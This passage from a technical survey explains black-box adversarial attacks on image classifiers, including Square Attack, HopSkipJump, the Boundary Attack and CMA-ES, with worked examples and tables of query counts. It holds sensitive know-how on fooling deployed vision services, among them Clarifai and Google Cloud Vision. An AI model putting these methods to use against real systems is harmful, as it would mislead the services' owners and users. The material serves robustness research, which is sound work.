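and the attacker can maximise each term separately by moving every number the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, as the Fast Gradient Sign Method does. This puts the picture at a corner of the cube.

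Real networks aren't linear, but when Moon, An and Song ran PGD on CIFAR-10 until it converged, most of the changes still ended at +ε or −ε (*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, 2019). The corners are therefore a good place to search, and an attacker can ignore the values in between and choose only a sign for each number.

That still leaves 2^3,072 corners for a CIFAR-10 picture. Moon and colleagues search them greedily. Their program starts with every number at −ε, measures how much switching each one to +ε would raise the loss, and makes the switch that raises it most. When no further switch raises the loss, it looks for numbers to switch back.

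Measuring every candidate again after each switch would take too many queries, so the program keeps the old measurements in a sorted list and repeats only the one at the top. If that candidate's new gain is still larger than the old gains of all the others, the program switches it. This is sure to find the best candidate only if gains never grow as more numbers switch, a property called submodularity. The attack loss does not always have this property. In a two-pixel counterexample from the paper, switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −ε and by 1.43 if the first is at +ε. Even so, on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures the greedy search generally reached about the same loss as white-box PGD.

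The program also starts with large blocks instead of single pixels. For ImageNet, it divides a 256 by 256 pattern into 32 by 32 blocks, which leaves 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 signs to choose. It then splits each block into four and repeats the search, though most attacks succeed before the blocks get very small.

On Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05, this attack averaged 376 queries on the pictures where NES also succeeded, compared with 603 for the bandit attack and 1,660 for NES. Lacking the gradient is a bigger disadvantage at smaller budgets. At 0.01, the attack fooled the classifier on 81.3% of pictures within 10,000 queries, ahead of the bandit attack (72.4%) and NES (48.2%) but well behind white-box PGD, which fooled it on 99.5% with 20 gradient steps.

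### Square Attack

Square Attack also searches the corners, but without a fixed grid or a list of gains. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts the red, green and blue values up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random. Convolutional networks, the type used in most of these experiments, are particularly sensitive to such stripes.

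At each later step, the program picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour. Inside the square, it sets every red, green and blue value to the original image's value plus or minus ε, depending on the sign for that colour. It then queries the classifier with the new picture and keeps the picture if the margin has fallen. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the program can correct a bad choice.

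The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover 5% of the picture, and the program halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On a 224 by 224 picture, each square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, then 25, and eventually 3. The large early squares make coarse changes, which the smaller ones later refine.

The reason for using squares lies in how a convolutional network reads a picture. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, and each output is a weighted sum over one patch, say 3 by 3 pixels. To change an output as much as possible, the attacker may need to change the whole patch. A rectangle of *a* by *b* pixels contains

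$$(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1)$$

complete patches of *s* by *s*. With 36 pixels to change and 3 by 3 patches, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle 10. If the attacker scatters the 36 pixels, there may be none. The argument covers only the first layer, and only the largest change that is possible there.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different shapes on ResNet-50. Scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour took 73. Rectangles took 93. Starting with random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26.

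With a budget of 0.05, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify every picture it had originally labelled correctly. On another network, VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks. Changes of this size are visible, however. With a smaller budget of 4/255, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible, the average on ResNet-50 rose to 652 queries and the failure rate to 0.3%.

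### Direct search

In his 2026 talk, Royer classes Square Attack and the attack by Moon and colleagues as forms of direct search, an older family of derivative-free methods. A basic direct search keeps a current point, a step size α and a set of trial directions. If a step in one of these directions improves *f* by more than a small threshold proportional to α², the program moves there and doubles α. If none does, it stays and halves α. SimBA keeps its step fixed and accepts any improvement, while Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule, whether or not its steps improve *f*.

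To prove that a direct search makes progress, mathematicians need at least one trial direction to point partly uphill, whatever the gradient. They measure how well the directions cover the space by the cosine of the angle between the worst-case gradient and the trial direction nearest to it. With the four compass directions on a flat map, the worst-case gradient points diagonally, and the cosine is about 0.71. With up and down moves in each of *n* coordinates, the worst-case cosine is 1/√*n*.

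For smooth functions, the search then needs at most on the order of *n*²/τ² queries to bring the length of the gradient below a tolerance τ. Choosing random directions at each step reduces this to *n*/τ², with high probability. Royer gives the same dependence on dimension for gradient estimation along random directions, so these bounds are no general reason to prefer random search. A short gradient also doesn't guarantee a wrong label, because the search may have stopped at a minor peak of the loss.

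Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a similar result for a variant of their attack that draws a separate sign for every pixel, assuming a smooth loss and no budget. The proof does not cover the faster version with one sign per colour. If the gradient alternates between plus and minus like a checkerboard, its effects cancel within every 2 by 2 square, so changing such squares does not reveal it.

Royer also presented work from Bastien Cavarretta's thesis on attacks whose perturbations have a chosen structure. For example, a low-rank perturbation is a sum of a few patterns, each the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. In one 32 by 32 colour channel, a rank-3 perturbation takes 3 × (32 + 32) = 192 numbers to describe, compared with 1,024 for an arbitrary one.

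Perturbations of a fixed rank form a curved set, as do those whose L2 size exactly equals the budget. A straight step usually leaves such a set. Direct search can handle this with a retraction, which *Direct-search methods in the year 2025* (2024) defines as a smooth map that turns a step into a path starting in the chosen direction and staying in the set. Cavarretta, Royer and two co-authors proved in 2025 that direct search on curved sets obeys a bound of the same form as the one for ordinary space. In numerical experiments on smooth problems in *Retraction based Direct Search Methods for Derivative Free Riemannian Optimization* (2022), a direct search that extends successful steps appeared to outperform a method that approximates gradients.

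The first tests on classifiers are small. Royer reports attacks on 75 CIFAR-10 pictures with up to 30,720 queries each, the number needed for ten PGD steps with one-sided finite differences. Trying a fixed set of directions worked well at low rank, but random directions scaled better at higher ranks. The comparison included a gradient-estimation method but not Square Attack, so it does not show whether these methods can compete with the best existing attacks.

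### Where random search beats gradient estimation

Random search's advantage is clearest under an L-infinity budget. The table shows results for Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05 and limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The NES figures come from Moon and colleagues and the rest from Andriushchenko and colleagues, so small differences between the rows mean little.

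| Attack | Untargeted: failure rate | Untargeted: average queries | Targeted: failure rate | Targeted: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 19.7% | 1,660 | 0.3% | 16,284 |
| Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 7.5% | 25,341 |
| Moon and colleagues | 1.5% | 722 | 0.0% | 7,184 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 4,584 |

Both corner searches use the full budget from the first query, while NES and the bandit attack approach it in small steps. The corner searches also have fewer settings to tune, which matters when every trial run uses queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that gradient masking can mislead attacks that estimate slopes from queries, but random search doesn't measure slopes.

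The advantage is smaller under an L2 budget, where the changes to all pixels share one allowance. To strengthen one square, Square Attack has to erase the perturbation in another. It still failed on fewer pictures than the bandit attack in untargeted tests on Inception-v3 (7.1% compared with 9.8%). But in targeted tests with up to 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5%, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack and 25.5% for the wave version of SimBA.

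## How can an attack work when the system returns only a label?

Labels alone give score-based methods little information, because a small change to a picture usually leaves its label the same. Finite differences then give a slope of zero for every number in the picture, NES averages differences that are all zero, and random search has no basis for choosing one change over another.

Small changes affect the label only near the decision boundary, which is the set of pictures where the two highest scores are equal. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from a picture that the classifier already mislabels, however different it is from the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The attack on Google Cloud Vision that began with a photograph of a dog also worked this way. Further queries make the change smaller, and many papers report the typical size of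 the change after a fixed number of queries.

### The Boundary Attack

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge presented the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet classifiers. Its untargeted version starts from random noise that the classifier mislabels, and its targeted version starts from a photograph of the target class.

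At each step, the program moves the picture in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the original, then queries the classifier. If the label is still wrong, the program moves the picture slightly towards the original and queries again. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong and otherwise goes back to the previous picture.

The program adjusts the length of the sideways steps according to how often they succeed in keeping the wrong label. Over a short enough distance, the boundary is nearly flat, so a random sideways step from a point on it is about equally likely to land on either side. If far fewer than half of the steps succeed, they are too long for this to hold, and the program shortens them. If half or more succeed, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way, and the search has converged when their length is close to zero.

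On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, both of which use gradients. The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 1.2 million queries would have cost about $2,900. Many of these queries go into making an already small change smaller. In one targeted attack, the picture clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, with no visible trace of the Dalmatian it had started from, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

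Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. These models were harder to fool. Most of the squared changes were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², at least 10,000 times as large as on ResNet-50, and some pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The paper shows ten examples but gives no success rate.

Failed steps are also useful, because they show which directions lead back to the original label. The Boundary Attack uses them only to adjust its step lengths, but a later label-only attack uses CMA-ES to learn which directions tend to succeed.

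### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the labels from both failed and successful steps to estimate the direction of the gradient. Let $S(x)$ be the margin $M(x)$ with its sign reversed, so that it is positive when the classifier mislabels the picture and zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only its sign, $\phi(x)$, which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. After a short step of length δ in direction *u*,

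$$S(x + \delta u) \approx S(x) + \delta\, \nabla S(x) \cdot u$$

The product $\nabla S(x) \cdot u$ is the directional derivative, or the slope of *S* along *u*. On the boundary $S(x)$ is zero, so the whole expression has the same sign as the slope, and the label gives that sign. For the original cat picture, $S(x)$ is −2. A short step that changes *S* by 0.01 in either direction leaves it negative, so the label is the same whether the slope is positive or negative.

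The program therefore places the picture on the boundary, queries *B* short random steps (probes) from there, and averages their directions, reversing those that gave the right label:

$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

This resembles the NES estimate but uses labels instead of losses. In practice, the program first subtracts the average label from each $\phi$, which reduces noise when the picture is slightly off the boundary and one label is more common.

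Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, the original is at (0, 0), and $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12$. The attacker doesn't know this formula. The nearest boundary point to the original is (1.44, 1.92), at a distance of 2.4. The search starts from (10, 0), which the classifier mislabels.

The program first finds the boundary by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a mislabelled picture and a correctly labelled one. The midpoint (5, 0) gets a wrong label, (2.5, 0) and (3.75, 0) get the right one, and (4.375, 0) gets a wrong one. The interval closes in on (4, 0), at a distance of 4. Four probes from there give these results:

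| Probe direction | Slope of *S* (hidden) | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | Wrong | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | Wrong | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −1) | −4 | Right | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | Right | (1, 0) |

The average is (0.3, 0.6), which points about 10 degrees away from the true gradient, (3, 4). The program takes a step in this direction. The length of step *t* is the current distance from the original divided by √*t*, so the first step has length 4 and leads to about (5.8, 3.6). The classifier mislabels this point too. (If it did not, the program would halve the step until it did.) The program then bisects between this point and the original, and finds the boundary at about (2.2, 1.4), which is 2.6 from the original. The step moved the picture further from the original, but the line back now crosses the boundary close to the boundary's nearest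 point to the original.

For real pictures, the estimated direction is much less accurate. Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes and increase the number in proportion to √*t*. If an attacker could measure 100 slopes exactly on a 224 by 224 picture, the typical cosine with the true gradient would be 0.026, as before. If the attacker knew only the signs of the slopes, the cosine would be √(2/π), or about 0.80, times as large, which is 0.021. So an attacker loses little by not knowing their sizes, as long as the picture is on the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat there.

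The distance that bisection leaves between the picture and the boundary has to be very small. In *d* dimensions, a random probe of length δ typically moves the picture about δ/√*d* towards or away from the boundary, which is δ/388 for a 224 by 224 picture. If the picture is much further than that from the boundary, nearly all the probes return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore continue the bisection under the L2 norm until the interval is $d^{-1.5}$ of its original length. This takes about 26 queries, far fewer than the probes use.

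With exact gradients, two classes and a smooth boundary, the search provably approaches a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points can have it too, so the search may end with a larger change than necessary.

### Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

An attacker can also search over directions from the original picture and look for the one in which the boundary is nearest. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes this as a parallel line of research to attacks like HopSkipJump. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, define the distance to the boundary along a direction θ as

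$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\}$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $y_0$ its true label and *f* the classifier. In the two-number example, this distance is 4 along (1, 0), 2.5 along (0.8, 0.6) and 2.4 along (0.6, 0.8). It usually changes smoothly with the direction, even though the label jumps. The attacker can therefore measure *g* by bisection and estimate its gradient from random changes to θ, much as NES does with the loss. Cheng and colleagues average 20 random changes per step. Their attack, which they call Opt, also fooled a model made of decision trees within 30,000 queries. Such a model has no gradient, even for its owner.

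Every measurement of *g* needs its own bisection. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these bisections by checking only whether the boundary is nearer in a changed direction, which takes one query at the current distance. In the example, the current direction might be (1, 0), with a distance of 4. A query at distance 4 along (0.8, 0.6) returns a wrong label, so the boundary is nearer in that direction.

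Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and Opt on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median L2 size of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
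| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A change of size 9.75, spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the image, shifts each one by about 6 steps out of 255, and a change of size 0.84 shifts each by about half a step. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJump's median change was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner averaged 0.96.

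Cheng and colleagues ranked the two older attacks differently. In their tests on ResNet-50, Opt reached an average size of 4.71 with about 127,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about 123,000. The Boundary Attack did much better in the table, with a median of 2.71 after 20,000 queries. A few difficult pictures can raise an average without affecting a median, but the two papers probably also ran the attack differently.

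*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches directions without estimating any gradient. It uses the L-infinity norm and, like Moon and colleagues, considers only directions that change every number by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every number going up, then reverses the sign for the whole picture, each half, each quarter and so on. After each reversal, it makes one query at the best distance found so far. It drops the new direction if the label is right, and otherwise measures the new distance by bisection. This check assumes that the label stays wrong beyond the first point where it becomes wrong along a direction, so it could miss a small mislabelled region closer to the original.

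### Comparing directions without measuring them

An attacker can choose the better of two directions without knowing either distance exactly. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) looks for a size of change at which one direction fools the classifier and the other does not.

Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.50, and reversing two different blocks gives new directions whose boundaries lie at 0.30 and 0.42. The program queries both new directions at 0.50, where both labels are wrong, then at 0.25, where both are right. At 0.375 only the first is wrong, so the program picks the first direction after six queries. It records 0.375 as that direction's distance, although the true value is 0.30. Bisecting from 0.50 to an accuracy of 0.001 would take nine queries for each direction.

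A variant, ADBA-md, needs fewer queries because it chooses the test sizes from the typical distribution of boundary distances. Let *p* be the probability that a direction's boundary lies within the test size. If the two directions are independent, exactly one of them fools the classifier with probability

$$2p(1 - p)$$

This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the program tests at the median of the distribution. Half of its attempts then succeed, so it needs two attempts on average. Each attempt takes two queries, which gives the total of four that Wang and colleagues report. They measured averages of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six networks. But a round ends after two queries if neither new direction beats the current best, so these averages don't directly test the calculation.

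ADBA-md and RayS were tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures per network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% of pictures and averaged 686 queries, while RayS succeeded on 98.8% and averaged 1,244. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 with the same L-infinity limit, though on different pictures and possibly with different weights.

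Wang and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of pictures against ResNet-50. This is hard to reconcile with the median L-infinity change of 0.017 that Chen and colleagues report on their ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which is well within the budget of 0.05. Different weights or attack settings might explain the gap. Comparing ADBA with RayS is more informative, because ADBA takes its directions from RayS and mainly changes how it compares them.

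### Moving along a curve in code space

Changes to individual pixels often look like noise. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an image generator *G* instead, a trained network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a picture. A second network, the encoder, converts the original picture $x_0$ into a code $z_0$. The program varies the code and queries the picture

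$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0)$$

The generator cannot reproduce the original exactly and tends to blur it. Adding only the difference between two generated pictures to the original preserves its fine detail.

The program estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of random probes, as HopSkipJump does, but makes the probes in code space. It then searches along a semicircle from the original's code to the current code on the boundary. The semicircle comes from CGBA, an earlier attack on pixels. If the two codes are a distance *D* apart, a point on the semicircle at an angle ψ from the direction of the current code lies *D* cos ψ from the original's code, so no point on the curve is further away than the current code.

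In the two-number example, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (4, 0) crosses the boundary at exactly the nearest point, (1.44, 1.92). This is because lines from any point on a semicircle to its two ends meet at a right angle (Thales' theorem). In more dimensions, this works only if the boundary is flat and the estimated direction is correct, because the estimate determines the plane of the semicircle.

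Khine and colleagues argue that using differences between generated pictures gives the search up to twice as many dimensions as the code has. Their proof establishes only an upper limit. Because $z_0$ stays fixed throughout an attack on one picture, the search varies only as many numbers as one code contains.

Tests of the method used 200 ImageNet pictures per network, or 200 pairs of pictures for targeted attacks. The table shows average L2 sizes for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, which has a different design.

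| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | CGBA | 23.0 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | Latent geometric chords | 7.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | HopSkipJump | 61.9 | 37.0 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | CGBA | 88.5 | 83.0 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | Latent geometric chords | 65.9 | 24.3 | 12.8 |
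| Vision transformer, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 28.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | CGBA | 13.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | Latent geometric chords | 11.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The paper claims that its method makes a change six times smaller than CGBA's in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. The change is about 1.7 times smaller than HopSkipJump's. On the vision transformer, CGBA ends with a smaller change than the paper's method, although Khine and colleagues care more about how the pictures look. They measure structural similarity with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical pictures. After 10,000 queries, their targeted attacks on ResNet-50 scored 0.96, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJump.

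Khine and colleagues' targeted results may depend on more than labels. If the starting code does not produce the target label, their method adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss. An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute that loss for the target classifier, and their description of this step does not specify which model supplies the gradient.

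## How do genetic algorithms and CMA-ES search for an image?

Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES keep a group of candidates, called a population, whereas random search repeatedly changes a single picture. In each round, or generation, the program queries the system with the candidates, picks the best, and uses those to make new ones. The methods differ mainly in how they make the new candidates.

A generation of 20 candidates normally takes 20 queries, so it has to make more progress than 20 steps of random search would. In return, the program gets information about several regions at once and can test all the candidates in parallel.

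### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm makes new candidates by combining pairs of old ones and then changing the results at random. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used one for targeted attacks on classifiers that report scores. Their program starts with six copies of the original picture, each with different random noise within an L-infinity budget. It measures the quality of each candidate, its fitness, as

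$$F(x) = \log p_t(x) - \log \sum_{c \neq t} p_c(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. A candidate with a target probability of 1% has a fitness of −4.60, and one with 2% has −3.89.

The program copies the best candidate into the next generation unchanged, so the best fitness never falls. For each of the other five places, it draws two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{F/\tau}$. If τ is 1, the candidate at 2% is about twice as likely to become a parent as the one at 1%, and a smaller τ favours the best candidates more strongly. In crossover, the child then takes each pixel value from one parent or the other. In mutation, each number has a 5% chance of receiving fresh noise (about 154 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture). The program then projects the child back into the budget.

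Crossover can combine useful changes that arose in different candidates, such as one in the sky and one in the foreground, but it helps only if their effects roughly add up. The paper's crossover formula sets the first parent's share of the pixels to its fitness divided by the sum of both fitnesses. With fitnesses of −4.60 and −3.89, the worse parent would supply 54% of the pixels, so the program presumably uses a different rule.

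Alzantot and colleagues compared the attack with ZOO, using a random target class for each picture.

| Classifier | Budget | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

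The ImageNet attack needed two additions. It enlarges noise from a smaller grid, as ZOO does, and it makes mutations rarer and smaller whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations. Without these additions, the attack took a median of 97,493 queries.

By 2018, ZOO was easy to beat. Alzantot and colleagues also report that their attack needs 25% fewer queries than NES on Inception-v3, using a median of 14,737 queries for NES. But Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 for the same network and budget, which would reduce the saving to 4%. The later corner searches needed fewer queries than either attack.

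*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) combines a genetic algorithm with ideas from Square Attack. Its candidates start with vertical stripes, and each mutation changes a square. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet pictures, with pixel changes limited to 6 steps out of 255, the median number of queries was 276 on Inception-v3, compared with 263 for Square Attack, and 211 on ResNet-50, compared with 248. Keeping a population therefore made little difference in these attacks.

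On CIFAR-10 their attack succeeded clearly more often than Square Attack, but the comparison may have been flawed. Against one network, Square Attack's success rate fell from 88.5% of pictures with a budget of 6 to 87.0% with a budget of 18, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution uses the differences between candidates to decide how far to move. Su, Vargas and Sakurai used it in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to look for a single pixel whose change in colour alters the label. They did not limit how much the colour could change. Each candidate has only five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

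To make a child, the program picks three candidates at random and computes

$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

(The paper's formula has a plus sign inside the brackets, but standard differential evolution subtracts.) Suppose the three are (10, 12, 200, 40, 40), (14, 20, 250, 100, 0) and (12, 16, 150, 100, 20). Half the difference between the last two is (1, 2, 50, 0, −10), so the child is (11, 14, 250, 40, 30), a slightly redder pixel nearby. Each child competes only with the candidate it would replace, which keeps the population varied. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences between them shrink, which makes the steps smaller.

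Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 generations. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, altering one pixel changed the label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the pictures on three networks. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 68.36%, comes from a version of the dataset from the competition site Kaggle. That version contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures, and the tests on it included pictures the networks had already misclassified. On ImageNet, the attack changed the label of 16% of 150 pictures on AlexNet, an older network, with an average of 25,600 queries.

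Changing random pixels to random colours also worked surprisingly often. On the Kaggle pictures, it fooled two of the networks 49.7% and 41.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 72.9% for differential evolution. The gap was wider on the third network, at 15.6% against 63.5%. It is unclear how fair this comparison was, because Su and colleagues say that both methods had 80,000 evaluations but also describe the random search as 100 tries per picture.

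### CMA-ES

CMA-ES does not combine individual candidates. It draws all of them from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud to make candidates like the best ones more likely. For a population of λ candidates, it draws

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The mean *m* is the centre of the cloud, and the step size σ sets its overall width. The covariance matrix *C* describes the cloud's shape. The diagonal entries of *C* determine how widely each number varies, and the other entries determine which numbers tend to rise or fall together.

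The program ranks the candidates and gives weights to the best half. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a 2026 workshop paper, use the common choice

$$w_i \propto \log\frac{\lambda + 1}{2} - \log i$$

for the candidate in place *i*, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The mean then moves by the weighted average of the best steps, where $y_{(i)}$ is the step of the candidate in place *i*:

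$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma \sum_i w_i\, y_{(i)}$$

Hansen's tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) is the usual reference for the other two updates. The standard update of the covariance matrix is

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p\, p^\top + c_\mu \sum_i w_i\, y_{(i)}\, y_{(i)}^\top$$

The product $y y^\top$ is a matrix that stretches the cloud along the direction *y*, so the last term stretches it along the steps that have just worked. The middle term stretches it along the evolution path *p*, a sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves count less. The constants $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ control how quickly the new shape replaces the old one.

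The step size depends on whether successive moves agree. The program keeps a second path, $p_\sigma$, which it rescales as though the cloud were round, and compares its length with the length to be expected if selection were random:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{N}(0, I)\|} - 1\right)\right)$$

If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, the path grows long and σ increases, but if the moves cancel out, the path stays short and σ shrinks. The constants $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ control how quickly σ changes.

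### One generation in two dimensions

The two-number picture from the label-only attacks serves as an example again. The original is at (0, 0), the classifier gives a wrong label wherever $3x_1 + 4x_2$ exceeds 12, and the nearest boundary point is (1.44, 1.92). The cloud starts at (4, 1), 4.12 from the original, with σ = 1 and a round shape. The program draws six candidates, ranks the mislabelled ones by their distance from the original, and puts any with the right label last.

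| Candidate | Step from the mean | Label | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | Wrong | 2.92 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | (−1, 1) | Wrong | 3.61 | 2 |
| (4, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | Wrong | 4.03 | 3 |
| (4.5, 0) | (0.5, −1) | Wrong | 4.50 | 4 |
| (5, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | Wrong | 5.22 | 5 |
| (3, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | Right | 3.04 | 6 |

The formula gives the best three candidates weights of 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. Their weighted average step is (−1.24, 0.56), so the mean moves to (2.76, 1.56), which is 3.17 from the original.

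For the covariance matrix, take $c_1$ = 0.1 and $c_\mu$ = 0.2, which are round numbers for illustration. Both paths start at zero and, if they fade by half in each generation, become (−1.53, 0.69) after the usual scaling. The new matrix is

$$C = 0.7\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}2.33 & -1.05\\-1.05 & 0.48\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1.72 & -0.76\\-0.76 & 0.46\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.28 & -0.26\\-0.26 & 0.84\end{pmatrix}$$

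The cloud is now about 1.4 times as long as it is wide. Its long axis points up and to the left, about 10 degrees from the direction of the nearest boundary point. The path is 1.68 long, whereas random selection would give about 1.25 on average. With $c_\sigma$ = 0.5 and $d_\sigma$ = 1, the step size therefore grows from 1 to 1.18.

### Why a ranking is enough

The updates depend only on the ranks of the distances in the table, so squaring every distance or taking its logarithm would give the same next cloud. CMA-ES can also work without ranking the best candidates among themselves. With equal weights for the top three, the mean in the example moves to (3.17, 1.33), which is also closer to the original.

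Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, point out that a person can do the selecting, because the algorithm needs only the best few candidates. This suits people, who find it easier to choose between pictures than to score them consistently.

Using ranks also limits the effect of noise, which matters because neurons' responses are noisy. NES weights each direction by the measured difference, so one unusually large response can dominate the estimate. In CMA-ES with 23 candidates, the top candidate gets a quarter of the total weight, however strong its response was. Noise can still put the wrong candidates at the top, but averaging over several of them reduces the error.

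### The cost of a full covariance matrix

The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of numbers in the picture. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 numbers, so the matrix has 150,528², or about 22.7 billion, entries, which take up about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Learning them would also take far too many queries, because the standard learning rates for the matrix are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of dimensions.

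A common remedy is to keep only the matrix's diagonal, which has 150,528 entries. In the two-number example, this would keep 1.28 and 0.84 but set −0.26 to zero, so the cloud could become wider than it is tall but could not tilt.

Another remedy is to search fewer numbers. The program can search for a noise pattern of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours and then enlarge it. This pattern has 588 numbers, so its full covariance matrix has only 345,744 entries. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) instead describes the change to the image as a set of overlapping transparent shapes. A circle takes seven numbers (two for its centre, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency), so 100 circles take 700. The program keeps a single set of shapes, alters it at random and accepts improvements, so it is closer to random search than to a genetic algorithm.

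### Searching the codes of an image generator

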